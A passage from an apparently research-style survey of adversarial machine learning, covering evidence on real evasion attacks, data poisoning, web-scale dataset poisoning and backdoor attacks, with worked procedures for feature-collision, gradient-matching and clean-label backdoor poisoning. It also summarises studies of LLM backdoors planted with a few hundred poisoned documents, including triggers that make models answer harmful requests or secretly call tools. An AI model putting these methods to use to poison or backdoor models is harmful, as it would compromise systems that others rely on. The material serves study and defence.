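When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, the success rates of some attacks fell from 50–90% to at most 6.6%, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the recognition model. The memory protects real signs but makes false ones more dangerous, and testing on single images would not reveal either effect.

Other popular examples have a similar weakness. A driver might alter a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but a person can review the photograph. A forger might alter a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount, but a bank teller can compare the image of the cheque with the amount paid. Gilmer and colleagues argue that the attacker would do better with a method that also works against human reviewers, such as an ordinary forgery or a spray that makes the plate unreadable in photographs.

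### Evidence from companies

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no evidence of an incident caused by adversarial examples or involving gradients. They also examined data from a security company's deep-learning detector for phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small selection of the rest, Apruzzese and colleagues found decades-old tricks.

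This is good evidence that simple tricks still work, but much weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. The 9,000 pages were close to the detector's decision boundary. An attacker who followed Biggio and colleagues' advice would aim for a confident error, and if the attack succeeded, the detector would pass the page as harmless without sending it to an expert. Such an attack might never appear in an incident database either. Apruzzese and colleagues ask in their slides whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

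They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their expertise in phishing. The winners submitted their solution last and the third-placed team first, so an attack that uses few queries can still take a lot of human work. In a review of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences, only three gave the cost of an attack or defence in money, and none counted the human work.

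The model is only one part of the system an attacker has to beat. Facebook's spam filter, for example, has several layers, each combining machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. Only a few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The filter also delays its response, which makes it harder for a spammer to learn from its decisions.

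Some reports of real attacks are also less relevant than they seem. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposed real-world cases, mainly from the MITRE ATLAS catalogue. It lists common problems with them, including attacks that wouldn't serve a real attacker's goals and attacks that academics carried out on live systems without malice. The academics' attacks show that such attacks are possible, but not that a real attacker would have a reason to carry them out.

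In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 AI practitioners about their own systems. Of the practitioners, 17.3% said they had seen someone get around an AI system, but only three people described what the researchers classed as evasion. One said that job applicants tailored their applications to the software that screened them. The other two described recognition errors in self-driving vehicles but doubted that anyone had caused them deliberately. Another participant had seen users try different comments to find out what triggered a spam or abuse filter, much as Lowd and Meek's spammer did with an algorithm, and then share what they learned.

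Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 practitioners about what outsiders could access. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both see the model and submit inputs, as a white-box evasion attack requires. A larger share, 34.6%, reported that outsiders could submit inputs, whether or not they could see the model.

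About 36.5% of participants allowed outsiders no queries, about 15.5% allowed fewer than 100, and a similar share set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that eight of the eleven black-box attacks used for comparison needed. But those attacks also work on systems that allow more queries, and about 24% of participants allowed at least 1,000 or set no limit.

The participants came mainly from online communities, LinkedIn and personal contacts, so they may not represent the industry. The 4.1% figure doesn't cover stolen models, insiders or attackers who use a surrogate. Nearly half of the participants adapted models from third parties, and an attacker who can get the same starting model may be able to build a good surrogate.

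*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, from May 2026, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of evidence that real intruders use gradients, though a new search might find some. The paper argues that the most practical attacks make changes without querying the model or knowing anything about it.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) also accepts that real attackers may not use gradients, and suggests that they could make random changes, keep those that work best and repeat, much as Square Attack does. A gradient shows an attacker which changes matter most, but someone with enough queries may find some of them by trial and error. A gradient attack can therefore reveal errors that criminals might reach without computing gradients.

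### Why small perturbations are still worth studying

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* rightly calls resistance to small changes a minimal requirement when the attacker can change a picture in any way that leaves its content clear. Such an attacker can make very faint changes too, so a model that fails against those also fails against this attacker. But resisting small changes is nowhere near sufficient for security.

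Small perturbations don't describe what every real attacker does. Malware authors can't adjust every byte slightly, because the program would stop working. An attacker with no copy of the model and only 50 queries may be unable to find a small adversarial change even if one exists. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

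Defending against small changes can also make a simpler attack easier. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. On CIFAR-10, this would take about 16 attempts on average against the best robust network, compared with about 200 against the best ordinary one.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors, in the same paper, about how much such errors matter. He argued that security depends less on how many inputs a model gets wrong than on whether an attacker can find the errors easily, repeat them and use them against other models. The fast gradient sign method produces only a tiny fraction of all possible images, but most undefended models misclassify almost all of the images it produces.

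Small perturbations also make a convenient test problem, because the altered images don't need new labels. Gilmer and colleagues report that Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy intended them as a toy problem and hoped solutions would carry over to harder ones. But the best solutions mostly involved training directly against the chosen norm, and they did not carry over to other threat models.

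Researchers can also use small perturbations to study how models generalise, without any attacker in mind. In earlier work on an artificial high-dimensional dataset, Gilmer and others proved that a model with even a small error rate on ordinary inputs must have errors close to most of those inputs. An attacker could reliably find errors even when the error rate was below one in 100 million. The networks they trained were already almost as robust under ℓ2 as their error rates allowed, so making them much more robust required reducing those error rates. Nobody had shown that this strict limit also holds for real images.

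Gilmer and colleagues suggest that security researchers test models on kinds of change absent from training. For example, a developer might train a classifier on rotated and blurred pictures, then test it on pictures with new backgrounds or lines drawn across them. Zimmerli and colleagues' experiment with coloured shapes was one such test. These tests can show whether a defence works against changes its developer didn't train it to handle, though they don't find the worst case.

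## What changes when the attacker can alter the training data?

An attacker who alters the training data can make a model err on inputs that the attacker never touches. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer can't edit the competitor's messages, so it can't use an evasion attack. But if the filter learns from the mail that a company's staff receive, the retailer can influence it by emailing them.

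### Poisoning research before deep learning

Research on poisoning is older than Szegedy and colleagues' paper on adversarial examples. In 2008, Nelson and others attacked a Bayesian spam filter in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. Their attacker sends spam full of words that are common in ordinary mail. Once the filter has learned from this spam, it treats those words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate messages. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), Cinà, Grosse and colleagues surveyed more than 100 papers on poisoning and traced the subject back more than 15 years to computer security.

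In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used gradients to design poisoned training examples. As *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes the procedure, the attacker copies a training example, flips its label, and moves it a small step in the direction that most increases the model's error on separate validation data. The attacker then works out how the trained model would change, recomputes the gradient, and repeats the process until the error stops rising. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that a single poisoned example raised the error rate on handwritten digits to between 15% and 20%.

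Biggio's group published a gradient attack on training data a year before its gradient attack on PDF detectors. From about 2017, deep-learning researchers looked for poisoning methods that would work on large networks. They took several from work on adversarial examples, including small perturbations, projection onto a perturbation budget and random restarts.

### One optimisation problem inside another

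Let D be the clean training data and P the poisoned examples. Suppose the attacker wants the trained model to give a target input x_t the wrong label y_adv. The attacker solves

minimise L(x_t, y_adv, θ*) over all allowed P,

where θ* = arg min over θ of the average loss on D ∪ P.

The second line describes the defender's ordinary training. The attacker looks for poison that will make this training produce a model with the error the attacker wants. Such a nested problem is called a bilevel problem.

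A simple spam filter shows how the two levels interact. Suppose each message has a suspicion score, and training sets the threshold halfway between the average score of legitimate messages and the average score of spam. The legitimate training messages score 1, 2 and 3 and the spam scores 7, 8 and 9, so the threshold is 5. The attacker wants the filter to block a legitimate message that scores 4, so they add two training messages that score 2 and are labelled as spam. This lowers the spam average from 8 to 5.6 and the threshold from 5 to 3.8. The filter now blocks the target but still classifies the six original messages correctly.

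Here the attacker can calculate the trained model by hand from a formula, but no such formula exists for a neural network. To compute the exact gradient, the attacker would have to work backwards through the entire training run. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes this as intractable for deep networks. An evasion attacker with a copy of the finished model needs only one backward pass through it.

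One approximation, MetaPoison, follows only a few training steps at a time. Geiping and colleagues estimate that even this takes as much computation as roughly 8,900 passes through the training data. The attacker also doesn't know the defender's random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples, so the poison has to work across many possible training runs.

### Indiscriminate and sample-specific poisoning

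For an indiscriminate attack, the first line of the problem becomes

maximise L(V, θ*) over all allowed P,

where V is a set of clean validation examples. Cinà and colleagues point out that the attacker's aim then conflicts directly with training, which lowers the loss on the same kind of data. The attacks on deep networks that they knew of had to alter a large share of the training set. They considered it an open question whether indiscriminate poisoning could seriously harm such networks in practice. A defender who measures accuracy before deployment would also notice a large drop.

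A sample-specific attack aims at only a few chosen inputs, so it barely changes overall accuracy, and an ordinary accuracy test won't reveal it. Other attacks target more inputs, but not all of them. Jagielski and others, for example, describe attacks on a subpopulation, such as all inputs that share certain features.

Attackers can also use poisoning to violate privacy. In 2022, Cinà and colleagues wrote that they knew of no poisoning attack with this goal, but Tramèr and others described several that year in *Truth Serum*. In one, the attacker adds wrongly labelled copies of another person's record to the training data. The trained model's output for that record then depends much more on whether the correctly labelled original was also in the data, so the attacker can query the model to find out whether it was.

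### Feature collision

The simplest way to poison a network is to add the target itself to its training data with the wrong label. This fails if a person checks the labels. Shafahi and colleagues therefore proposed clean-label poisoning, in which every poisoned example appears to have the right label.

They first attacked networks that reuse an existing feature extractor. The extractor, f, turns an image into a list of 2,048 numbers, and the developer trains only a final layer that maps those numbers to labels. Suppose the attacker wants the model to call a particular photograph of a fish, t, a dog. The attack works as follows:

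1. Choose an ordinary photograph of a dog, b, as the base image.
2. Look for an image x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖². The first term makes the image resemble the fish in the extractor's features, and the second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog.
3. To do so, start from b, take a gradient step that reduces the feature distance, move the result part of the way back towards b, and repeat.
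4. Put the image where the developer will collect it. A person sees a dog and labels it "dog".

When the developer trains the final layer, the decision boundary has to move to put the poisoned image on the dog side. The fish has almost the same features, so it usually ends up on that side too.

The poisoned image is an adversarial example for a clean model, which would classify it as a fish. Shafahi and colleagues note that the developer who trains on it is unknowingly doing a kind of adversarial training. The network learns the correct label for the altered dog, but as a side effect it misclassifies the unaltered fish.

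Shafahi and colleagues ran this attack 1,099 times, each time with a different target and one poisoned image among 1,801 training images. It succeeded every time, and the model's accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 points on average. They warn that a 100% success rate isn't generally possible. In this experiment, the final layer had more weights than there were training images, so it could fit all of them, including the poison. The attacker also had an exact copy of the extractor. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) calls the method reliable on white-box models but reports that it works less well when the attacker's extractor differs from the victim's, because two images with similar features in one extractor may have very different features in another.

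The attack also becomes much harder when the developer retrains every layer. The early layers then learn to distinguish the poisoned dog from the fish, so the two no longer have similar features and the fish keeps its correct label. To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues overlaid each base image with a copy of the target at 30% opacity, and used 50 poisoned images made from different bases. On CIFAR-10, about 60% of these attacks succeeded when the target was a bird and the desired label was "dog". Attacks on unusual targets succeeded more often. The success rate was 70% for aeroplanes that the network had classified correctly by a narrow margin, compared with 53% for aeroplanes chosen at random.

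### Gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues attacked networks that the developer trains from scratch. They reasoned that training on the mislabelled target would work because its gradient pushes the parameters towards the desired error. The attacker can't insert the target, but may be able to alter correctly labelled images so that they push the parameters in the same direction. Let xᵢ be the images the attacker controls, yᵢ their correct labels and Δᵢ the changes. The attacker minimises

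B = 1 − cos( ∇_θ L(x_t, y_adv), Σᵢ ∇_θ L(xᵢ + Δᵢ, yᵢ) ),

where cos is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the target is an otter and the attacker wants the label "labrador". The steps are:

1. Take a network trained on clean data, which may be a public one, and compute the gradient for the otter with the label "labrador".
2. Select some labrador photographs from the training set and change each pixel by a random amount of at most ε.
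3. Shift, crop and flip the photographs at random, as the developer's training program probably will.
4. Compute B, adjust the changes to reduce it, and project them back into the budget.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 250 rounds, restart from new random changes seven times, and keep the set with the lowest B.

Geiping and colleagues proved that if the gradients stay aligned during training and the training steps are small enough, each step also reduces the loss for the wrong label. The attacker aligns the gradients for only one set of parameters, but the developer's parameters keep changing. In a test on one network, the alignment stayed positive throughout training.

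The main results for clean-label poisoning are:

| Method | What the developer trains | Poisoned share of the training set | Limit on each image | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Final layer only, dogs and fish | 1 image, about 0.06% | Penalty on distance | 100% |
| Feature collision with overlay | All layers of a pretrained network, CIFAR-10 | 50 images, about 0.1% | 30% overlay | about 60% |
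| Feature collision | Whole network from scratch, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 16/255 | 1.25% |
| Gradient matching | Whole network from scratch, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 16/255 | 90% |
| Gradient matching | Whole network from scratch, ImageNet | 0.05% | 8/255 | 80% |

The last three rows come from Geiping and colleagues, who tested each method on 10 targets and trained eight networks for each target, so the percentages are imprecise. The 1.25% is for an 18-layer network. On a six-layer network, with a limit of 32/255, feature collision succeeded 52.5% of the time and gradient matching 86.25%.

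### The ε-ball in a new role

Clean-label poisoning reuses the perturbation budget from evasion research. Geiping and colleagues keep each poisoned image within an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around the original by projecting it back after every step, as in projected gradient descent. Shafahi and colleagues' attack on the final layer still succeeded every time when they limited the change in each pixel to 2 of the 255 brightness steps.

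The random shifts and crops in gradient matching serve the same purpose as expectation over transformation. When the developer randomly altered the training images and the attacker did not account for this, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 100% to 32.5%. It rose back to about 91% when the attacker simulated the alterations.

In an evasion attack, the norm ball limits changes to the input that the model has to classify. In a clean-label attack, the target stays the same, and the ball instead limits changes to training images so that people will still label them correctly. A norm is a crude measure of whether they will. An overlay at 30% opacity can change a pixel by as much as 76 brightness steps, almost ten times the limit of 8, yet Shafahi and colleagues found some of these overlays hard to notice.

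### The two threat models compared

| Element | Evasion with small perturbations | Clean-label, sample-specific poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | An error on an input that the attacker alters | An error on an input that the attacker leaves alone |
| Budget | Size of the change to one input | Number of poisoned examples, and the size of the change to each |
| Knowledge | The finished model, if the attack is white-box | Perhaps the model's design and some of the data, but not the random choices in training |
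| Access after training | The attacker must control the input | None, but the attacker must know the target in advance |
| Order of play | The defender trains, then the attacker responds | The attacker poisons the data, then the defender trains |
| Cost of testing an attack exactly | One prediction | One full training run |

An attacker who poisons the data before training has to guess how the defender will train. In a harder benchmark, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a perturbation limit of 8/255, Geiping and colleagues made their poison using one network design. It succeeded 45% of the time against that design but only 8% of the time against another, VGG11. When they made the poison using three designs, including VGG11, its success rate against VGG11 rose to 35%. Against a Google service that didn't reveal its model, the poison produced the desired label in one run out of five, even with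 a looser limit of 32/255.

The defender acts after the poisoning attacker, and can inspect the data before training and the model afterwards. This should help if the defender looks for poison and can recognise it. An evasion attacker's failed attempts may appear in a deployed system's logs, but a poisoning attacker may have finished months before training begins.

### Getting poison into a large dataset

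Most poisoning papers assume that the attacker can alter some of the data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) identified two ways to do this in practice.

Split-view poisoning works because many image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions. Each user downloads the images separately, sometimes years after the maintainers compiled the list. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys them can put different images at the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, for $60 a year. The researchers also bought a few domains for each of ten datasets, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

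The attacker can't change the captions, but can look for images whose captions already contain the desired label. In a private copy of LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 such images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, all from domains an attacker could have bought for at most $1,000 in total. They then trained a model to match images to text, and the attack made it give a chosen image the wrong label 60% of the time. Because nobody checks hundreds of millions of images by hand, an attacker in this setting doesn't need to stay within an ε-ball.

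The second way, frontrunning, exploits datasets built from periodic copies of a website that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but Wikipedia copied its articles in a predictable order on published dates, so an attacker could edit each article shortly before it was copied. The copy would then keep the edit permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past editing records that malicious edits could get into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They made no edits themselves and concede that blocked accounts and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure.

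They also searched two of the image datasets for signs that someone had already used the domain attack and found none. Several maintainers have since published checksums that let users detect changed images. Cinà and colleagues, however, list cases of poisoning in practice, such as Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned offensive statements from its users in 2016. Tay's users did this without optimisation, like the simple evasion attackers that Apruzzese and colleagues found.

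Large language models learn from far more than Wikipedia. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in one modern training corpus, so poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would poison about 0.004% of that corpus. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) puts the same amount of poison at about 0.27% of another corpus, Dolma. The estimates differ by a factor of about 60, which would matter a lot if an attack's success depended on the percentage.

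### Counts instead of percentages

Souly and colleagues found that the success of a backdoor attack depends mainly on the number of poisoned documents. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the larger models saw far more clean text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which began as ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random gibberish. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

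With 250 documents, the attack worked at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100, it failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which gives the following comparison:

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| 250 poisoned documents as a share of tokens | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
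| Documents that make up 0.001% of tokens | about 71 | about 1,550 |

The last row shows why a budget stated as a percentage can mislead. Suppose a developer tests the smaller model by poisoning 0.001% of its data. That is 71 documents, probably too few to have any effect, so the model seems safe. The same percentage of the larger model's data is 1,550 documents, six times as many as the attack needs. Earlier work assumed that the attacker controls 0.1% of the data, which is about 155,000 documents for the larger model. This assumption makes the attack look much less practical than it is.

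Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution of poisoned documents by clean text. Another likely reason is that ordinary documents almost never contain the trigger, so they provide little evidence against the poisoned ones. The simple spam filter behaves differently because every message affects the same two averages. With a thousand times as much ordinary mail, the attacker would need a thousand times as many poisoned messages. The percentage of poisoned data may therefore still be a suitable measure for models of that kind and for some indiscriminate attacks.

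Two further experiments supported the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. In one, Souly and colleagues taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger, poisoning between 0.1% and 5% of the data. In the other, they fine-tuned a finished model (trained it further on a smaller dataset) to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

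The number 250 isn't a general threshold, however. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to fine-tune a model with 4 billion parameters so that a trigger would make it secretly use a software tool. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their percentage, but no attempt succeeded with fewer than 750, even when they made up 49% of the data. The percentage still affected secrecy, because the model tended to misbehave without the trigger as well when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

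Souly and colleagues tested only three amounts of poison in their main experiment, no model above 13 billion parameters, and only simple behaviours. In the German experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. They didn't test whether it survives the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) partly answers that question for a model with 4 billion parameters. After three kinds of further training, the attack succeeded in 20% to 24% of cases when given 32 tries at each. But this was a single training run with 0.1% of the data poisoned, far more than 250 documents, so it doesn't show that 250 would be enough to compromise a finished assistant.

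## What makes a backdoor a different kind of attack?

A backdoor attack has two stages. During training, the attacker teaches the model to associate a trigger with an answer the attacker chooses. Once the model is in use, the attacker adds the trigger to an input and gets that answer. A retailer who poisons a spam filter to block a competitor's email has to know the target email in advance but doesn't alter it. A backdoor attacker has to control the input at test time, as in an evasion attack, but can decide later which inputs to use and can reuse the trigger as often as they like.

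Ordinary tests don't reveal the association, because ordinary inputs don't contain the trigger. Suppose a classifier adds up weighted pixel values and returns "7" if the total is positive and "1" otherwise. In every ordinary picture, the bottom right pixel is black and has a value of 0, so its weight doesn't affect the total. If poisoned examples push that weight up to 10, the classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures stays the same. But turning the pixel white, which gives it a value of 1, adds 10 to the total, so a picture of a 1 with a total of −6 now has a total of 4 and is classified as a "7".

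### BadNets

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) did much the same with neural networks. They copied some of the training pictures of handwritten digits, added a bright pixel in the bottom right corner, gave the copies wrong labels and retrained the network. They tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a wrong one. A network trained only on clean data had an error rate of about 0.5% on clean digits. The backdoor raised this by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave at least 99.9% of the triggered digits the attacker's label. In another version, the trigger made the network label each digit as the next one up, and this worked more than 99% of the time.

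The attack on digits succeeded when 10% of the training images were poisoned, but it probably needed far fewer. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) repeated it on CIFAR-10 and found it very effective with about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the training set.

Gu and colleagues also attacked a network that finds and classifies American traffic signs, using a dataset of 8,612 images. The trigger was a picture the size of a Post-it note on the sign, and the attacker wanted the network to classify stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs.

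| Trigger | Accuracy on all clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

They also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They conclude that all three networks would pass a validation test, which is true if the user checks only average accuracy. A user who checked each kind of sign separately might have noticed that accuracy on speed-limit signs had fallen by 12 points in the network with the bomb trigger.

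### Ordinary glasses as a key

The attacker in *BadNets* controls the whole training process. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor without seeing the model or the rest of the training data. The paper's example is an insider on a data-collection team who wants a face-recognition system to mistake people for a colleague with access to more of the building. On a dataset of about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people, a model without a backdoor had an accuracy of 97.83%.

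| Trigger | Poisoned images | Share of the dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's face, with slight random noise | 5 | under 0.001% | 97.50–97.85% | 100% |
| Medium-sized glasses | 57 | about 0.01% | 97.5–98.0% | about 90% |
| Random pattern blended into the whole picture | 115 | about 0.02% | 97.82% | 97.4% |

The shares make the attack look slightly easier than it is. All the poisoned images carry one person's label, and the dataset averages fewer than 500 pictures per person. So 57 poisoned images are more than a tenth of the pictures with that label, and someone checking that person's pictures might find them.

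Chen and colleagues also tested wrong keys, such as a different pair of glasses, and none worked. The right pair can be an ordinary one from a shop, and anyone who knows about the backdoor can wear it. In an earlier evasion attack on face recognition, the attacker had to design special glasses for each wearer. The backdoor was less reliable with real glasses than with edited pictures. Five people posed in real sunglasses at five angles each. With 40 poisoned images, the attack worked at every angle for two of them, but for the other three it still failed at some angles with 200 poisoned images.

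### Routes of access

An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, by training the model for someone else, or by publishing a model for others to download.

| Route | What the attacker controls | What limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | Some training examples, and perhaps their labels | The user chooses the model's design, trains it and can inspect the data |
| Outsourced training | The data actually used, the training settings and the final parameters | The user specifies the design and checks accuracy on private test data |
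| Downloaded model | All of the original training | The user may retrain part of the model for a new task |

A dishonest trainer doesn't have to disguise the poisoned examples because, as Cinà and colleagues point out, the user never learns what data the trainer used. The trainer can even set the parameters by hand. An attacker may not need the original training data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes an attack in which the attacker generates artificial training examples from a finished model, adds a trigger to them and retrains only a few layers.

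A backdoor in a downloaded model has to survive the user's own training. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs and retrained its final layers to recognise Swedish ones. On clean signs, the new network was 74.9% accurate, compared with 72.7% for one retrained from a network without the backdoor. With the trigger, the backdoored network's accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the other's was 70.2%. When they multiplied the input weights of the units that respond to the trigger by 20 before retraining, accuracy with the trigger fell to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%. The attack survived retraining in a weaker form, in which the trigger lowered accuracy but no longer let the attacker choose the answer.

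A clean pretrained network sometimes makes an attack on the user's data harder. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, when the user trained only the last layer of such a network, the attacker needed 230 poisoned images instead of 57 to exceed 90% success with sunglasses as the trigger. But with the random pattern, 11 images were enough for 99.9% success.

### Patch, functional and semantic triggers

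Cinà and colleagues distinguish three main kinds of trigger. A patch trigger replaces a small block of neighbouring pixels, as the Post-it note does. A functional trigger transforms the input, for example by warping it slightly or blending a pattern into it. To blend a pattern k into an image x, the attacker computes

αk + (1 − α)x.

When a trigger pattern is blended into an image with weight α = 0.2, a pixel of brightness 100 under a pattern pixel of 200 becomes 120. A semantic trigger makes a plausible change to what the picture shows, such as adding sunglasses or altering a facial expression. In text, the trigger can be a phrase, and in source code it can be lines that never run, so the program still works.

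These kinds of trigger differ in how conspicuous they are. A patch is easy to apply to a physical object but easy to see. A blended pattern can be nearly invisible, but the attacker usually has to edit the whole image, which is difficult when the input comes directly from a camera. Sunglasses are easy to see but unlikely to arouse suspicion.

Some functional triggers let the attacker choose, at test time, which wrong label the model outputs. *IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this by generating a different faint pattern for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The attack succeeded up to 91.3% of the time with as little as 0.16% of the training set poisoned, or about two images per class.

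### Making the trigger the easiest thing to learn

Wrong labels can reveal a backdoor. Turner and colleagues poisoned 100 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in the standard way, then scored every image with a classifier trained on 1,024 clean ones. The roughly 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. Anyone who looked at those 20 could see that their labels were wrong.

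Adding the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, the obvious alternative, hardly works. Even when Turner and colleagues added the trigger to a quarter of the images in a class, the attack exceeded 50% success for only one of the ten classes. When a network can recognise a bird from its shape, training does little to make it rely on a pattern in the corner.

Their solution was to make the bird harder to recognise:

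1. Take a picture of a bird and an independently trained network.
2. Use projected gradient descent to raise that network's loss on the picture, within a limit small enough that a person still sees a bird.
3. Add the trigger and keep the label "bird".
4. Put the picture in the training set. At test time, add the trigger alone to a picture of something else.

Training adjusts a network more strongly on examples it gets wrong. With the usual loss, the adjustment to the correct label's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that label. If p is 0.95 for an ordinary bird and 0.05 for an altered one, the adjustment is 19 times as large for the altered bird. The trigger is the clearest feature the altered birds share, so much of that adjustment goes into learning it.

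With 75 such images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for five of the ten target classes, and clean accuracy didn't noticeably change. The perturbations had an ℓ2 size of up to about 1.18 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, over twice the usual budget in evasion tests, but every image that Turner and colleagues inspected still looked correctly labelled.

They confirmed the mechanism by removing the trigger from the poisoned images during training. The network's loss on those images stayed high, so it had been relying on the trigger. They also tried using an image generator to make the images harder to recognise, but this worked less well. They suggest that the blurred results contain few clear features, so the network learns to use the trigger only when other features are missing, and a clear picture of a horse overrides it at test time. Random noise had a similar effect, since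 a little helped the attack but a lot ruined it.

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) still describes clean-label backdoors as generally less effective than backdoors that use wrong labels, even when they poison more examples. The gap may depend on the method, since *Narcissus* (2022) reports a clean-label attack that needs only examples of the target class and poisons 0.05% of the training set.

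### Backdoors and universal perturbations

A backdoor trigger resembles a universal perturbation, since both are a single change that works on many inputs, but a backdoor attacker creates the weakness that the trigger exploits. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found that one barely visible change could make a network misclassify most natural images, and that it often worked on other networks too. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, perturbations with a norm of at most 4% of the image's norm fooled leading classifiers about 80% of the time or more. Nobody had tampered with those classifiers, and Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as bugs in non-malicious models.

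| | Universal perturbation | Backdoor trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the weakness | Ordinary training | Poisoned data or a dishonest trainer |
| When the attacker acts | After training | During or before training, and again at test time |
| Choice of pattern | The attacker has to search for one that works | The attacker can choose almost any pattern |
| Effect on an honest model | Many errors | Usually few errors |

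A researcher can check the last difference by testing the trigger on a clean model. Gu and colleagues did this for a backdoor that made the traffic-sign network return a random wrong label. The yellow square reduced the clean network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, probably because it covered part of the sign. It reduced the backdoored network's accuracy from 86.4% to 1.3%, so nearly all of the effect came from the poisoning.

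Some attacks combine backdoors with adversarial examples, so the attacker creates only part of the weakness. *Silent Killer* (2023) describes an attacker who computes a universal perturbation on a surrogate model and uses it as the trigger for poisoned data. The perturbation already pushes images towards the target label, and the poison strengthens this effect. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023) cites an argument by Xia and others that enlarging an existing flaw is easier than planting a new one.

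A backdoor can also respond to triggers the attacker didn't intend. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) shows that projected gradient descent aimed at the backdoor's label can find other triggers that work about as well as the original. Chen and colleagues' test with wrong keys therefore shows only that other ordinary glasses don't activate the backdoor. Someone with access to the model might still find another trigger by searching.

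### Measuring success and stealth

Researchers judge a backdoor by two figures. One is accuracy on clean inputs. The other is the attack success rate, which Turner and colleagues define as

P( f(T(x)) = y_target, given that y ≠ y_target ),

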